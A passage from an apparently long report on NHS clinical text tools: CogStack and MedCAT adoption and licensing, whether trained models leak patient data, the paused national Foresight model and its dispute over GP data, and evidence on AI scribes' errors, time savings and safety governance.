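| East Anglia | Adoption under way in 2021; missing from the 2025 list | Nothing in the announcements explains why it disappeared |
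| Leeds, Liverpool and Lancashire | On the 2025 list | No public account of live use seems to exist |
| Southampton | On the 2025 list | The announcements name no hospital, department or number of users |

Hospitals often use software for years without writing about it, so a lack of publications does not mean that the platforms are idle. East Anglia is the most likely place for a project to have stopped, though the later list may be incomplete.

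NIHR Maudsley BRC's page on CogStack now gives a total of 16 NHS trusts and three regional secure data environments, including "commercial and community adaptations". Plans for the London environment, discussed below, list only three London trusts as fully deployed and others as in progress. The plans are undated and may be older than the page. The counts may also differ because a trust can count as "deployed" once it has installed the software, long before a clinic relies on it.

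According to CogStack's notes on MedCAT, the university hospital in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, has contributed a Dutch model, which anyone with the right dictionary licence can download. Its developers trained it on Dutch medical articles from Wikipedia. They also trained a separate model that recognises denied conditions in Dutch clinical notes. In Australia, the Monash Partners health science centre won AU$1.92 million for a local deployment, which gives some idea of what adoption costs even when the code is free.

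### What a new hospital has to supply

HFMA describes a free and a paid version of CogStack. The free version is a "shell" without any AI learning built in, so a hospital that chooses it has to build up the medical knowledge as the London team did and employ staff to check what the software learns. Organisations in Australia and South Korea have chosen the free version. The paid version comes already trained. Its licence was still being finalised in May 2024, and neither HFMA nor the launch announcements give a price.

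A hospital taking the free route can download several trained models from CogStack. Most were trained on MIMIC-III, a public set of American intensive care records, so they would help with standard medical terms but less with the shorthand of an NHS outpatient letter.

Buying the trained version removes only part of the work. Engineers still have to connect each old and new record system, which took much of the effort at King's and UCLH. Someone must write the DPIA, and a clinical safety officer must assess any use that affects treatment.

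Clinicians also have to check the model on local notes. Improving a general model typically takes 500 documents. If two clinicians each spent five minutes on every document, they would need about 83 hours in total. A trust could find that time once, but new projects and changes in how staff write would require more.

The model from King's performed well on common conditions at UCLH even before local training, which is the best argument for the paid version. But the King's redaction model did much worse at Guy's and St Thomas' than at King's. A buyer can reasonably expect a head start on diagnoses, but should test de-identification on its own letters before relying on it.

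### From a shared project to a company

In 2021 HDR UK described every part of CogStack as open source under the Apache 2 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. MedCAT changed to the Elastic License 2.0 on 4 August 2022. A hospital can still run, alter and pass on MedCAT free of charge, but nobody may offer it to others as a hosted or managed service. Copies obtained under the Apache licence keep their old terms.

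The change stops a large technology company from selling MedCAT as a cloud service without paying its developers. It could also affect the NHS, because a trust that ran MedCAT on its own servers for several neighbouring hospitals might be providing a managed service. Such an arrangement would therefore need legal advice or the developers' permission.

HFMA reported that the NHS organisations that developed CogStack co-own it, so money other trusts spend on it stays "within the NHS family". This is a good reason to prefer it to a commercial rival, but HFMA's report predates the company. CogStack Ltd is a spinout from King's College London, University College London and four NHS trusts: King's, Guy's and St Thomas', South London and Maudsley, and UCLH. The launch announcements don't state how much each owns. James Teo, a co-founder, spoke of expanding with "future investments", and outside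 investors would expect part of the profit.

A practical advantage of forming a company is that it can employ people to maintain the safety documents NHS England expects of a supplier and to take calls when a data feed fails.

Teo, Tom Searle and Richard Dobson, the three founders, also wrote or supervised much of the published research on CogStack, which affects how readers should treat that evidence. The launch announcement states that hospitals using the platform recovered their full investment within two years, but does not explain which hospitals or costs it counted. Research grants and NHS England paid for much of the early work, so the founding trusts' own spending would be a poor guide to what a new customer has to recover.

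NIHR Maudsley BRC's page lists automated coding and partnerships with life science companies among the planned sources of revenue. Selling coding software to hospitals raises few new questions about consent, but work for drug companies raises more. The citizens' jury that accepted the use of free text in research heard no evidence about commercial use. There seems to have been little news of the company itself in 2026, although the London team presented its CogStack Coder prototype that June.

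### Whether a trained model may leave the hospital

CogStack Ltd installs its software inside hospital networks or secure data environments, so the notes can stay there, although its trained models have to leave because the paid version depends on them. According to the launch announcement, the models contain only "representations of coded clinical information" and "will not ever release confidential information".

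This is mostly reasonable for MedCAT's main model, which stores medical terms and an average context for each concept. Once the average for heart rate covers thousands of mentions, no single patient's note can be recovered from it.

The argument is weaker for rare concepts. MedCAT's training formula gives full weight to the first mention of a concept and less to each later one, so if a rare disease came up only once, its numbers mostly reflect the words around that mention. An expert might work out roughly what the sentence was about, though not its exact wording. The synonym list is another weak point, because annotators add phrases to it directly from patients' notes, such as the "poor" from UCLH's ear clinic letters. They could add a phrase containing a name by mistake, but staff could find it by reading the list before releasing the model.

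Models that generate text carry a greater risk. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had memorised. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document.

A study of clinical text was more reassuring, but it tested a different type of model. Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, which fills in missing words instead of writing passages, on American hospital notes with invented patient names. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), they reported that simple methods could not meaningfully link those names to the patients' conditions, but warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed. The AnonCAT redaction software learned from notes full of identifiers, so it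 needs its own test before it leaves a hospital.

Regulators do not accept a general assurance either. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, recognises in its guidance on AI that some models contain personal data, either because they store training examples by design or because an attacker can infer details from their output. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, similarly advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining that data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The board's opinion does not bind Britain, but it is a sensible standard for a hospital.

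A trust can send an anonymous model to another trust like any other software, but sending a model that contains confidential information discloses patients' data and needs its own legal basis. UCLH already requires the same approval to use models trained on its data as to use the data itself.

NHS trusts have shared models, including some that King's trained and that UCLH and Guy's and St Thomas' tested. Hospitals could make sharing safer by deleting concepts that appeared only a few times, reading through the added synonyms, and trying to extract patient details from any model that generates text. Au Yeung and colleagues avoided much of the risk of memorised patient notes in their model, NHS-LLM, by adapting Meta's language model LLaMA with sources such as the NHS website and national treatment guidelines. They plan to add clinicians' feedback and knowledge from patient records, which would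 bring back that risk.

### Plans for London's secure data environment

Regional secure data environments offer another way to share the results of text analysis. Blackpool Teaching Hospitals' *What is a Secure Data Environment?* describes a system where staff remove or obscure personal details, and only approved users can see the data while the system monitors their activity. The environment for Blackpool's region, Lancashire and South Cumbria, combines data from GP practices, hospitals, mental health services and social care. The "Lancashire" listed in the CogStack launch may be this environment rather than a hospital, since the developers count three regional environments among their deployments.

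Undated plans for CogStack in London would keep most of the text within each trust. The trust's existing software would extract SNOMED CT concepts from letters and reports, and researchers would analyse the results. Some of this would run through FLIP, which appears to be the federated learning and interoperability platform that the imaging centre's £16 million grant helped to build. Federated learning trains a model on local data at each hospital and then combines the results, so the records do not leave the hospital. But the updated model still moves between sites, which leaves open the questions about data it may have memorised.

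The more ambitious part of the plan is to connect CogStack to GP systems and extract concepts from GPs' notes, which the planners describe as a first for the NHS. Hospital platforms such as the one at King's have lacked GP records, so researchers have seen little of what patients told their GPs before a referral.

However, GP practices are legally responsible for their own records, and a hospital's approval does not cover them. Each practice, or a body acting for many of them, would need to agree. The citizens' jury considered a similar case, and most of its members wanted patients to be able to opt out. MedCAT would also need new local training, because a GP's note from a ten-minute appointment is very different from a discharge summary.

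## Foresight: a model of patient histories and the limits of permission

The plan to search GPs' notes in London depends on the agreement of the practices that hold them. In 2025, GPs' representatives objected to the national version of Foresight because nobody had told them how the project was using their patients' records. Foresight is an AI model that predicts a patient's next diagnosis, symptom or treatment from the earlier ones. CogStack's developers trained the first version on hospital records, using MedCAT to extract events from the notes. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the second, national version on coded records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England paused the national version within weeks of its announcement, and it was still paused in late 2026.

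### From a set of notes to a forecast

The language models behind chatbots learn by predicting the next word in a text. Foresight learns in the same way, but from medical events. In the hospital version, MedCAT extracts the conditions, drugs, symptoms and procedures from a patient's notes. The software then puts them in date order and adds structured facts such as age and sex. Take an invented patient:

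*Male, 61, type 2 diabetes, metformin, 62, chest pain, angina, 64, breathlessness*

During training, the model predicts the next event from part of a timeline and is adjusted when the prediction does not match the record. After many corrections, it can assign a probability to every event in its vocabulary. For this man, heart failure might be among the most probable.

To predict further ahead, the software picks a likely next event, adds it to the timeline and predicts again. Each run gives one possible future. If 18 of 100 runs include heart failure within a year, the man's estimated risk is 18%. The study's preprint, *Foresight* (2022), suggests that such a simulation could in theory continue until the patient's death. The forecasts would probably get less reliable the further ahead the simulation runs, since each one builds on earlier predictions.

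An ordinary risk calculator predicts one outcome, such as a stroke, while Foresight can estimate any outcome in its vocabulary. But it learns from what staff recorded, which may differ from what happened to the patient. Diabetes appears in the timeline only when somebody writes it down, perhaps years after it began, and any mistakes MedCAT makes also end up in the timeline.

### What the hospital study measured

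The published study, Kraljevic and colleagues' *Foresight* (2024), appeared in The Lancet Digital Health. It used records from King's, from South London and Maudsley, and from MIMIC-III, the American intensive care collection. According to *Clinical Insights* (2024), a review of language models in medicine, they covered more than 800,000 patients. The main test was whether at least one of the model's ten most likely candidates was right:

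| Records | Next new disorder | Next new event of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| King's College Hospital | 68% | 80% |
| South London and Maudsley | 76% | 81% |
| MIMIC-III | 88% | 91% |

Ten guesses is generous, since a doctor could probably name ten likely conditions for an elderly patient with heart disease and be right quite often. The model did best on the American records, perhaps because intensive care patients have many conditions in common.

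Five clinicians also judged the model's forecasts for 34 invented timelines and found the top disorder relevant in 33 of them (97%). The forecasts looked sensible to clinicians, but this test can't show that they were correct, because invented patients have no real outcomes to compare them with.

NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025) describes this version as having been "trialled" at the two London trusts. The researchers tested the model on past records, and no doctor used its forecasts to treat a patient. A tool whose forecasts guided treatment would need a clinical safety case and would probably count as a medical device.

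### A national model without any notes

The national version used no free text, so it did not use MedCAT. It learned from codes that staff had entered in GP, hospital and other records. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) quotes Richard Dobson, a co-founder of CogStack Ltd and one of the project's leaders, who called the data "broad but shallow". He hoped to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans if they became available.

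Ellershaw's slides, *Foresight* (2025), report that he and his fellow researchers trained the model on about 8 billion events from eight datasets, or roughly 140 per person. The model's vocabulary had 40,000 entries, including codes from ICD-10, OPCS-4 and SNOMED CT. It had 243 million parameters, which is small compared with current language models, and training took four days on eight graphics processors. An earlier poster, *Foresight-SDE* by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events, so the team evidently changed its selection of data between the two.

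The training took place inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, and both the records and the model had to stay there. Amazon's cloud business and the software company Databricks helped to set up the processors. According to Ellershaw, these companies could not see the data or the model, or influence the research.

The team behind Foresight borrowed the design of Meta's Llama model but started training from random parameter values, so the model learned only from the NHS codes. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025), in The Observer, described Foresight as using Llama 2, which could suggest that the team fed patients' records to a chatbot.

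The researchers planned to predict the risk of about 1,500 diseases, both in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection and over 2023. They would check whether the model ranked patients correctly by risk and whether, for example, about a tenth of the patients given a 10% risk of a disease developed it. They also planned to compare results by age, sex and ethnicity, and to test the model against a much simpler statistical method. The test against the simpler method matters most, because a simple method that did as well would be cheaper and easier to explain.

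### A permission for COVID-19 research

NHS England began collecting coded GP records in 2020 to help with the pandemic. The collection covers every patient in England except those who have registered an objection with their GP practice, according to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, wrote the document as a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

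The GP data for Foresight came through an existing agreement. In 2020 the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of HDR UK, obtained access to study how COVID-19 affected people with other health conditions, and how those conditions affected COVID-19. The agreement named 16 universities as data controllers, the organisations that decide how personal data is used and are legally responsible for it. HDR UK had applied for the access but was not named as a controller.

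Many projects used this one agreement, and the centre's own Approvals and Oversight Board decided on each of them. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes the process as rigorous, with members of the public involved. However, two of the four researchers on the poster, Dobson and Tomlinson, listed HDR UK among their employers or affiliations. That doesn't show that the board favoured them, but it is a good reason for an outside body to look at the project as well.

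NHS England's published procedure sends requests for GP data to a Profession Advisory Group, which includes representatives of GPs and NHS England's Caldicott Guardian. medConfidential searched the public minutes and found no discussion of Foresight before its announcement. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of another NHS England advisory body, supports this. It lists the earlier reviews of the umbrella agreement, and the last one by the Profession Advisory Group was in July 2021, before Foresight began in 2023.

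Patients' opt-outs covered only some of the data. ZME Science reports that the researchers excluded the GP records of people who had refused to share them, but that the refusal did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. The national data opt-out did not apply either, because NHS England had set it aside for pandemic uses. medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for pandemic research but argues that it would not have been if Foresight was not pandemic research. Patients also could not withdraw later, because nobody can pick one person's records out of a trained model.

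### The dispute in May and June 2025

The universities announced the project on 7 May 2025, and the health and technology secretaries both praised it. The Joint GP IT Committee represents the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). On 29 May, it emailed NHS England, asking it to refer itself to the ICO and to pause the project in the meantime. Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* reports that the committee questioned whether the project was lawful.

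The doctors' bodies said nobody had told them that data collected for COVID-19 research was being used to train an AI model, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the RCGP, said in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that GPs "want to be sure data isn't being used beyond its scope". GPs are legally accountable when they share their patients' records, as Ali points out in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026).

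The researchers maintained that Foresight was COVID-19 research. Ellershaw's slides repeat that the data were available only for that purpose, and the planned tests covered the direct and indirect effects of the pandemic. But only one of the three project aims listed in the slides concerned COVID-19. The others were to show that the NHS could train AI on national data and to stimulate debate about how it should use those data.

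NHS England relied mainly on its safeguards. It had removed names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, and it kept both the records and the model under its control. Michael Chapman, its director of data access, conceded to reporters that with such rich data nobody could give "100 per cent certainty that somebody couldn't be spotted".

medConfidential argued that the data were still personal. A woman who has given birth three times is almost certainly the only person in England with those three delivery dates. Anyone who knows the dates could find her entry and read the rest of her history. The ICO's guidance treats records with a code in place of the name as personal data, although Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had called the data "anonymised".

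medConfidential's example is convincing about the records, though less so about the model. Ellershaw's slides suggest that Foresight works with calendar years and the patient's age, so it may never have seen exact delivery dates. A rare sequence of illnesses could still identify someone, and medConfidential complains that the project had no method for testing whether the model had memorised such sequences.

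Much of this argument was about privacy, but the committee's objection would still apply even if nobody could identify a patient. GPs had supplied the records for one purpose and wanted to know who had decided that the records could be used for another.

### What was paused, and what the reviews found

In early June, NHS England suspended Foresight while it investigated. According to medConfidential's account of the minutes of 5 June, NHS England also stopped letting the Data Science Centre approve its own projects. New projects would go to the Advisory Group for Data, which includes independent members.

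On 12 June the group considered eight other projects that were waiting to start. It supported four, so medConfidential was wrong to say that it turned down the majority. The group judged each project by how central COVID-19 was to it. It supported a study of the pandemic's effect on stroke and dementia, although the study was also intended to improve models for predicting risk. It did not support a study of emergency visits for dental problems, because parts of it had too little to do with COVID-19. It also did not support a study of hospital use in the last year of life, which it considered too broad.

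The group did not judge Foresight that day. By the same standard, it would probably have asked for changes, since a model that predicts 1,500 diseases is broader than a study of the last year of life. The researchers could have replied, correctly, that the pandemic disrupted care for every disease, but that argument would bring almost any health research within the permission.

The group also advised that applications should state when a project would create a model, and that someone should check how people use the model after the project ends. This would have helped with Foresight, because the umbrella agreement dated from 2020 and its title did not mention AI.

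The official findings are harder to establish because no full report seems to be public. NHS England gave its advisory group a confidential update in August 2025. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when somebody requested it.

The fullest account of the outcome comes from medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile article about a different project with some of the same leaders. According to the article, the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller. medConfidential's complaint was mainly about HDR UK's decisions, so it lapsed. The article also states that Foresight had not followed NHS England's rules, but that the ICO accepted NHS England's view that it was COVID-19 research.

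If this account is right, the regulator's finding does not fully settle who was responsible. The agreement named 16 universities as controllers, HDR UK's centre chose the projects, and the regulator then held NHS England responsible. A patient who wanted to object in 2024 would have had little chance of working out whom to ask.

medConfidential also reports that a new legal direction in 2026 allowed wider use of the GP data collected for COVID-19. This may remove the objection about purpose for future projects. It doesn't show that the earlier permission covered Foresight, and if anything it suggests that officials thought wider uses needed a new one.

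### A preprint without accuracy figures

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the model, which they now call Foresight-E. According to passages medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and had begun measuring the accuracy of its predictions. NHS England then paused their access. The researchers had not yet asked to export any results, which staff must check for identifying details before they leave the environment. So nobody outside the project knows how accurate the national model is, or whether it beat the simpler method.

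medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) asks what the announcement in 2025 was based on if no results had left the environment. The question is fairer to some of the publicity than to the rest. The universities mostly wrote that the model "could" help to identify people at high risk, which is a hope and needs no results. But NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, in the wording that medConfidential quotes, states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery". A model whose results nobody has checked demonstrates very little. On the other hand, the absence of exported results also suggests that the researchers kept to the export rules.

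The campaigners' other criticism is that HDR UK has never submitted Foresight to the advisory group. They also take the preprint's instruction to contact HDR UK first for access to the data as proof that it controlled access. An email address is weak evidence of that, and the board's role in approving the projects is much better evidence. Their point about the missing application is stronger, because other projects under the same agreement went to the group, and those that needed changes could revise their plans and try again.

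NHS England's page still describes the project as "currently paused". It also mentions plans to add clinicians' notes and to go beyond COVID-19.

### One hospital's records and everybody's

The two versions of Foresight have similar methods and some of the same developers, but very different sources of data:

| | Hospital version | National version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Notes and structured data | Codes only |
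| People | More than 800,000 | About 57 million |
| Who collected the records | The hospitals that treated the patients | GP practices, hospitals and national bodies |
| Usual route to approval | Each trust's research committee | HDR UK's centre, under an agreement with NHS England |
| Published accuracy | Yes | No |

A national model can learn from records that follow a patient from the GP to any hospital in England, whereas a hospital has records only of its own patients and loses track of them when they leave. National records also include enough people with rare diseases to learn from. But they hold only about 140 codes per person, which leave out most of what a doctor would write in a letter.

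A hospital can also settle questions of permission more easily than NHS England can. South London and Maudsley, for example, decides who may study the notes its own staff wrote, and patients who object know which organisation to contact. NHS England holds records that thousands of practices created, and it made a promise about their use when it collected them. When it let another organisation decide on individual projects, the people who had relied on that promise could no longer see what happened to the data.

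Hospitals can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. A trust might train a model under a research approval and then use it to choose which patients to call in, or let a company sell it elsewhere. Each step changes the purpose, and keeping the data inside the hospital doesn't by itself make the new use allowed. The safest course is to describe the model and its likely later uses in the first application, and to return to the committee if those plans change.

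Adding notes to the national version would change the kind of data as well as the purpose. The pandemic collection contains GPs' codes but not their free text, so NHS England would need a new collection, and GPs would have good reason to ask for clearer terms this time. The Brighton jurors were also more cautious about text than about codes. Masking would be a much larger problem than in one trust. If each person's notes contained just ten identifying details, masking 99% of them would still leave about 5.7 million in place.

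## Ambient voice and language-model tools: fast adoption since 2024

CogStack and MiADE work on notes that staff have already typed. Since 2024 many NHS clinicians have started using ambient voice tools, also called AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note or letter. Related tools use the same kind of language model to summarise a patient's record or draft a discharge letter. Scribes have spread much faster than any text-extraction platform, from a trial at a few London sites in May 2024 to a single purchase in July 2026 for 15 trusts and every GP practice in the Midlands.

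### From a conversation to a letter

In a hypothetical clinic visit, a patient mentions that she stopped ramipril in March because it made her cough, and that her sister thinks the trouble is her thyroid. The doctor asks about chest pain (she reports none), orders a thyroid test and tells her to ask her GP for more amlodipine.

A microphone on the desk records the consultation. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript and marks who spoke. A language model then uses the transcript and a template to write a note, leaving out small talk. In the trial led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, doctors could make a template by pasting in one of their own old notes with the identifying details removed. The doctor reads, corrects and approves the draft, which then goes into the electronic health record through a direct connection or by copy and paste.

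Record summarisers work from the patient's record instead of audio. The software fetches the patient's notes, results and prescriptions, gives them to a language model with an instruction such as "list the cancer treatment so far", and shows the answer to the clinician. Tools that draft discharge letters work the same way, with a standing instruction and a fixed layout. In August 2025 the government announced a pilot of such a tool at Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust. The tool runs on the NHS Federated Data Platform, the national system for combining hospital data.

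### Mistakes that read like good notes

Reviewers can trace the mistakes that concept extraction makes. MedCAT can misread or overlook a word, but it links every finding to words in the note. If it reports that the patient in the example has thyroid disease, a reviewer can click on "thyroid" and see that it came from her sister's guess.

A language model writes new sentences, and some of them may have no source at all. It can also leave something out, and a missing line looks the same as a line that nobody needed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes cases that Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, collected from the public:

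- A test result read "null demyelination". The scribe dropped "null", and the patient learned that they had nerve damage of the kind that underlies multiple sclerosis.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out the consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A note recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

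Extraction tools can also make errors like the dropped "null", as MiADE's models struggled with context too. But no extraction tool could have produced the Prozac sentence, because the drug was never mentioned.

These are patients' reports, so they show what can happen but not how often. The best-known error rates come from TORTUS, which supplied the scribe that Great Ormond Street tested. For a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, its researchers had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. The clinicians judged 1.47% of the sentences to be invented, and found that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Concordance's web guide, *NHS digital scribes*, gives similar figures and estimates that a 1% error rate would put mistakes in millions of notes. That estimate is too low, because the TORTUS rates are per sentence, not per note. If the errors fell at random,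 about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain an invented sentence. Many of these errors would be trivial, and the 1.47% is an average over several versions of the software, some of them poor.

Errors in a scribe's note are also harder to check later. A wrong code can be compared with the note it came from, but a scribe's note comes from a conversation, and hospitals may delete the recording soon afterwards. Platforms such as CogStack will then process the note as if it were accurate. If the note wrongly mentions Prozac, MedCAT would extract the drug name correctly and carry the error into the data.

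### Guidance that followed the users

Great Ormond Street began working with TORTUS in 2023 and ran its multi-site trial from May 2024 to April 2025. NHS England published its first guidance on AI scribes in the last days of that trial, and the UK government promoted it as a way to see more people in A&E.

In June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, warned NHS organisations that staff were widely using ambient scribes that did not meet NHS standards, which put patients' safety and data at risk. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint that surveyed 121 scribes on the market, concluded that clinicians might struggle to verify whether a tool was a registered device or met the safety standards. It found clear evidence of UK or NHS availability for only 46 of the scribes. For another 51, a buyer had to contact the company or book a demonstration.

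NHS England responded with a register of suppliers, which Price-Forbes called a "tactical response" in Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. It opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers, and NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) urged trusts to use it. It had 23 by late April, according to Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England's supplier registry* (2026), and 30 by October. Suppliers certify themselves. According to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026), its staff check only that the paperwork is complete.

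According to that same page, national planning rules now direct organisations to deploy the tools "at pace". Robinson (2026), in *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*, reports that NHS England's Midlands region then chose Heidi, a scribe company, as its sole supplier in July. The deal covers all 1,239 GP practices in the region and 15 acute and community trusts, according to HTN, a health technology news site. In October, Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Scribes Enter NHS Wards at Scale*, described a Leicester hospital trust giving scribes to thousands of clinicians.

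A purchase on this scale makes a tool available, but it does not show that anyone uses it.

Microsoft's Copilot, a language-model assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, reached NHS staff through software they already had. They use it mostly for emails, documents and meeting minutes. The Department of Health and Social Care reported in October 2025 that more than 30,000 staff at 90 NHS organisations had tried it and, by their own estimates, saved an average of 43 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot among its own civil servants the same year and found that people liked it, but found no good evidence that they got more done. Unlike the other tools in this section, Copilot is mostly used for work that doesn't involve patient records. A manager can summarise a meeting with it without a clinical safety case, but a doctor who pastes in a patient's notes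 and asks for a discharge letter is using it for a clinical task that nobody has assessed it for.

### How many minutes

Supporters of scribes mostly count minutes, and the counts vary a good deal:

| Where | How clinicians tested it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Great Ormond Street, 2023–24 | 48 simulated consultations with actors | 3 minutes 13 seconds per consultation |
| Great Ormond Street outpatients | 11 clinicians in real clinics | None in the length of the consultation |
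| London emergency department, 2024–25 | Before and after, within the multi-site trial | 6 minutes per note |
| Leicester | Pilot | 8 minutes per consultation |
| Leeds emergency department, 2026 | Three-month pilot | 13 minutes per consultation |
| NHS England's launch claim | None given | Up to 2 or 3 minutes per consultation |

The London trial is the largest British study, and NHS England cites it when recommending the tools. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Great Ormond Street's innovation unit, GOSH DRIVE, describes it as a non-randomised before-and-after trial. Observers in clinics at five sites timed what 104 clinicians did, first as they normally worked and then with TORTUS. They recorded 1,122 consultations without the tool and 1,068 with it. The median share of time that clinicians spent talking to, listening to or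 examining the patient rose from 70.0% to 86.5%, which the report gives as a relative increase of 23.5%. Appointments were 8% shorter with the tool.

The study also reports 17,452 consultations with the tool, but 94% of these took place at sites without observers. Every clinician used the old method first, so any other improvement in the meantime, including from getting used to being observed, would look like an effect of the tool. The observers timed only the appointment, so the figures exclude any time doctors spent at home correcting the tool's drafts or, before they had the tool, typing up notes.

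The larger gap for patient safety is that the trial did not score the notes. The unit's earlier, smaller outpatient study had scored them with a standard checklist for clinical letters and found no consistent improvement. The assessors agreed so poorly with each other that the unit asked clinicians for their opinions in the larger trial instead. The report's inclusion of better documentation among the tool's benefits therefore relies on users' opinions.

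The report bases its estimate of national savings on one emergency department, where the scribe cut the time for a note from 12 minutes to about six. This saved 47 minutes a shift and let each member of staff see roughly one more patient. York Health Economics Consortium, an independent group, valued the extra capacity at £5.4 million a year across 90 staff. The £658 million estimate for England works out at the same sum per head, about £59,500, multiplied by 11,055 A&E doctors. It assumes that staff can spend 80% of the saved time on more patients, which would not be possible in a department with a full waiting room and no free cubicles.

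Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (2026) reports that TORTUS cut documentation time by 61%, or 13 minutes per consultation. Those figures imply that clinicians had been spending about 21 minutes on each patient's paperwork, nearly double the London department's 12. The Leeds result is harder to judge because the article does not say how many clinicians or patients took part or who carried out the evaluation. It also reports no serious safety incidents during the pilot, but this means little without the number of consultations. Leeds is now extending the tool in stages to more of the department.

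The randomised trials so far come from outside the NHS. In 2025 Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles published one in *NEJM AI*. They assigned 238 doctors to one of two commercial scribes or to neither. Doctors with one of the scribes spent 9.5% less time on notes than the comparison group, and those with the other showed no significant difference. Both results are far below the 51.7% and 61% reported in London and Leeds. American doctors may start from different habits, but effects in medicine often shrink this much between uncontrolled and controlled studies, and the London and Leeds figures are probably high partly because those studies had no control group.

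The evidence that clinicians feel better is stronger. The London trial found significantly less mental effort and stress on a standard questionnaire, and Concordance cites a study at two American hospital groups in which burnout fell by 21 percentage points. People who volunteer for a tool tend to report that they like it, so these figures probably also overstate the benefit, but every study that measured how clinicians felt seems to have found an improvement.

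It is less clear what the NHS gains from the minutes saved. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, which saw "very little understanding of the outcomes (what those minutes enable)".

### One product, hundreds of safety cases

Under the two NHS safety standards, a scribe's supplier writes its safety case once, and every organisation that buys the product writes its own. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* sets out the division:

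| Matter | What the supplier provides | What each NHS organisation still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient safety | A safety case for the product, and evidence of its error rates | Appoint a clinical safety officer and write a safety case and hazard log for its own clinics |
| Patients' data | Security certificates, and an account of where recordings go | Complete a DPIA and tell patients |
| The record system | A working connection | Test it with its own version of the record |
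| After launch | Its own performance reports | Audit notes itself, with data it collects independently of the supplier |
| Harm to a patient | Whatever share the contract gives it | Probably remain liable, because it cannot hand over its duty of care |

A pilot doesn't excuse anyone from this, and it may last four months at most.

Some safety checks are worth repeating at each site, because a scribe that works in a quiet consulting room may fail in a resuscitation bay, and one that copes with London accents may not cope with Glaswegian ones or with speech slurred by a stroke. But most hazards, such as dropped negatives and swapped drugs, come from the product rather than the site. Hundreds of safety officers will now list these hazards separately, or more likely copy them from one another. NHS England promised example hazard logs and safety cases for early 2026. In May they were still unpublished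 and due at some point in 2026 or 2027, while trusts had already been told to deploy at pace.

Local monitoring is also bad at finding rare errors. Suppose one note in 20,000 leads to serious harm. A trust that runs 20,000 consultations a year through its scribe would expect one case and would probably blame a careless doctor. The same product might cause dozens of cases across the Midlands, but only somebody who collected all the reports would see this. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks across the NHS in England, doubts that anyone can yet do this. Its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an inquiry into scribes in adult acute care and notes that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are not mature enough to give confidence. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals*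 (2026) dates the launch to August and the findings to summer 2027, by which time many more trusts will have bought a scribe. HSSIB's May report on electronic prescribing had already found that national checks did not adequately oversee compliance with the digital safety standards, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS*.

Software updates are the other difficulty, because in ordinary use a supplier can replace the language model overnight for every customer. Great Ormond Street kept each site on one version of the software for as long as the site took part, so its results do not show the effect of updates. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to trust executives, tells them to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. A large trust might get these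 rights into a contract, but a GP practice seems unlikely to be able to enforce them.

### When a scribe is a medical device

Until this summer, a scribe officially had to be a registered medical device. NHS England's notice inviting suppliers to join the register, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, required at least Class 1 status, the lowest class.

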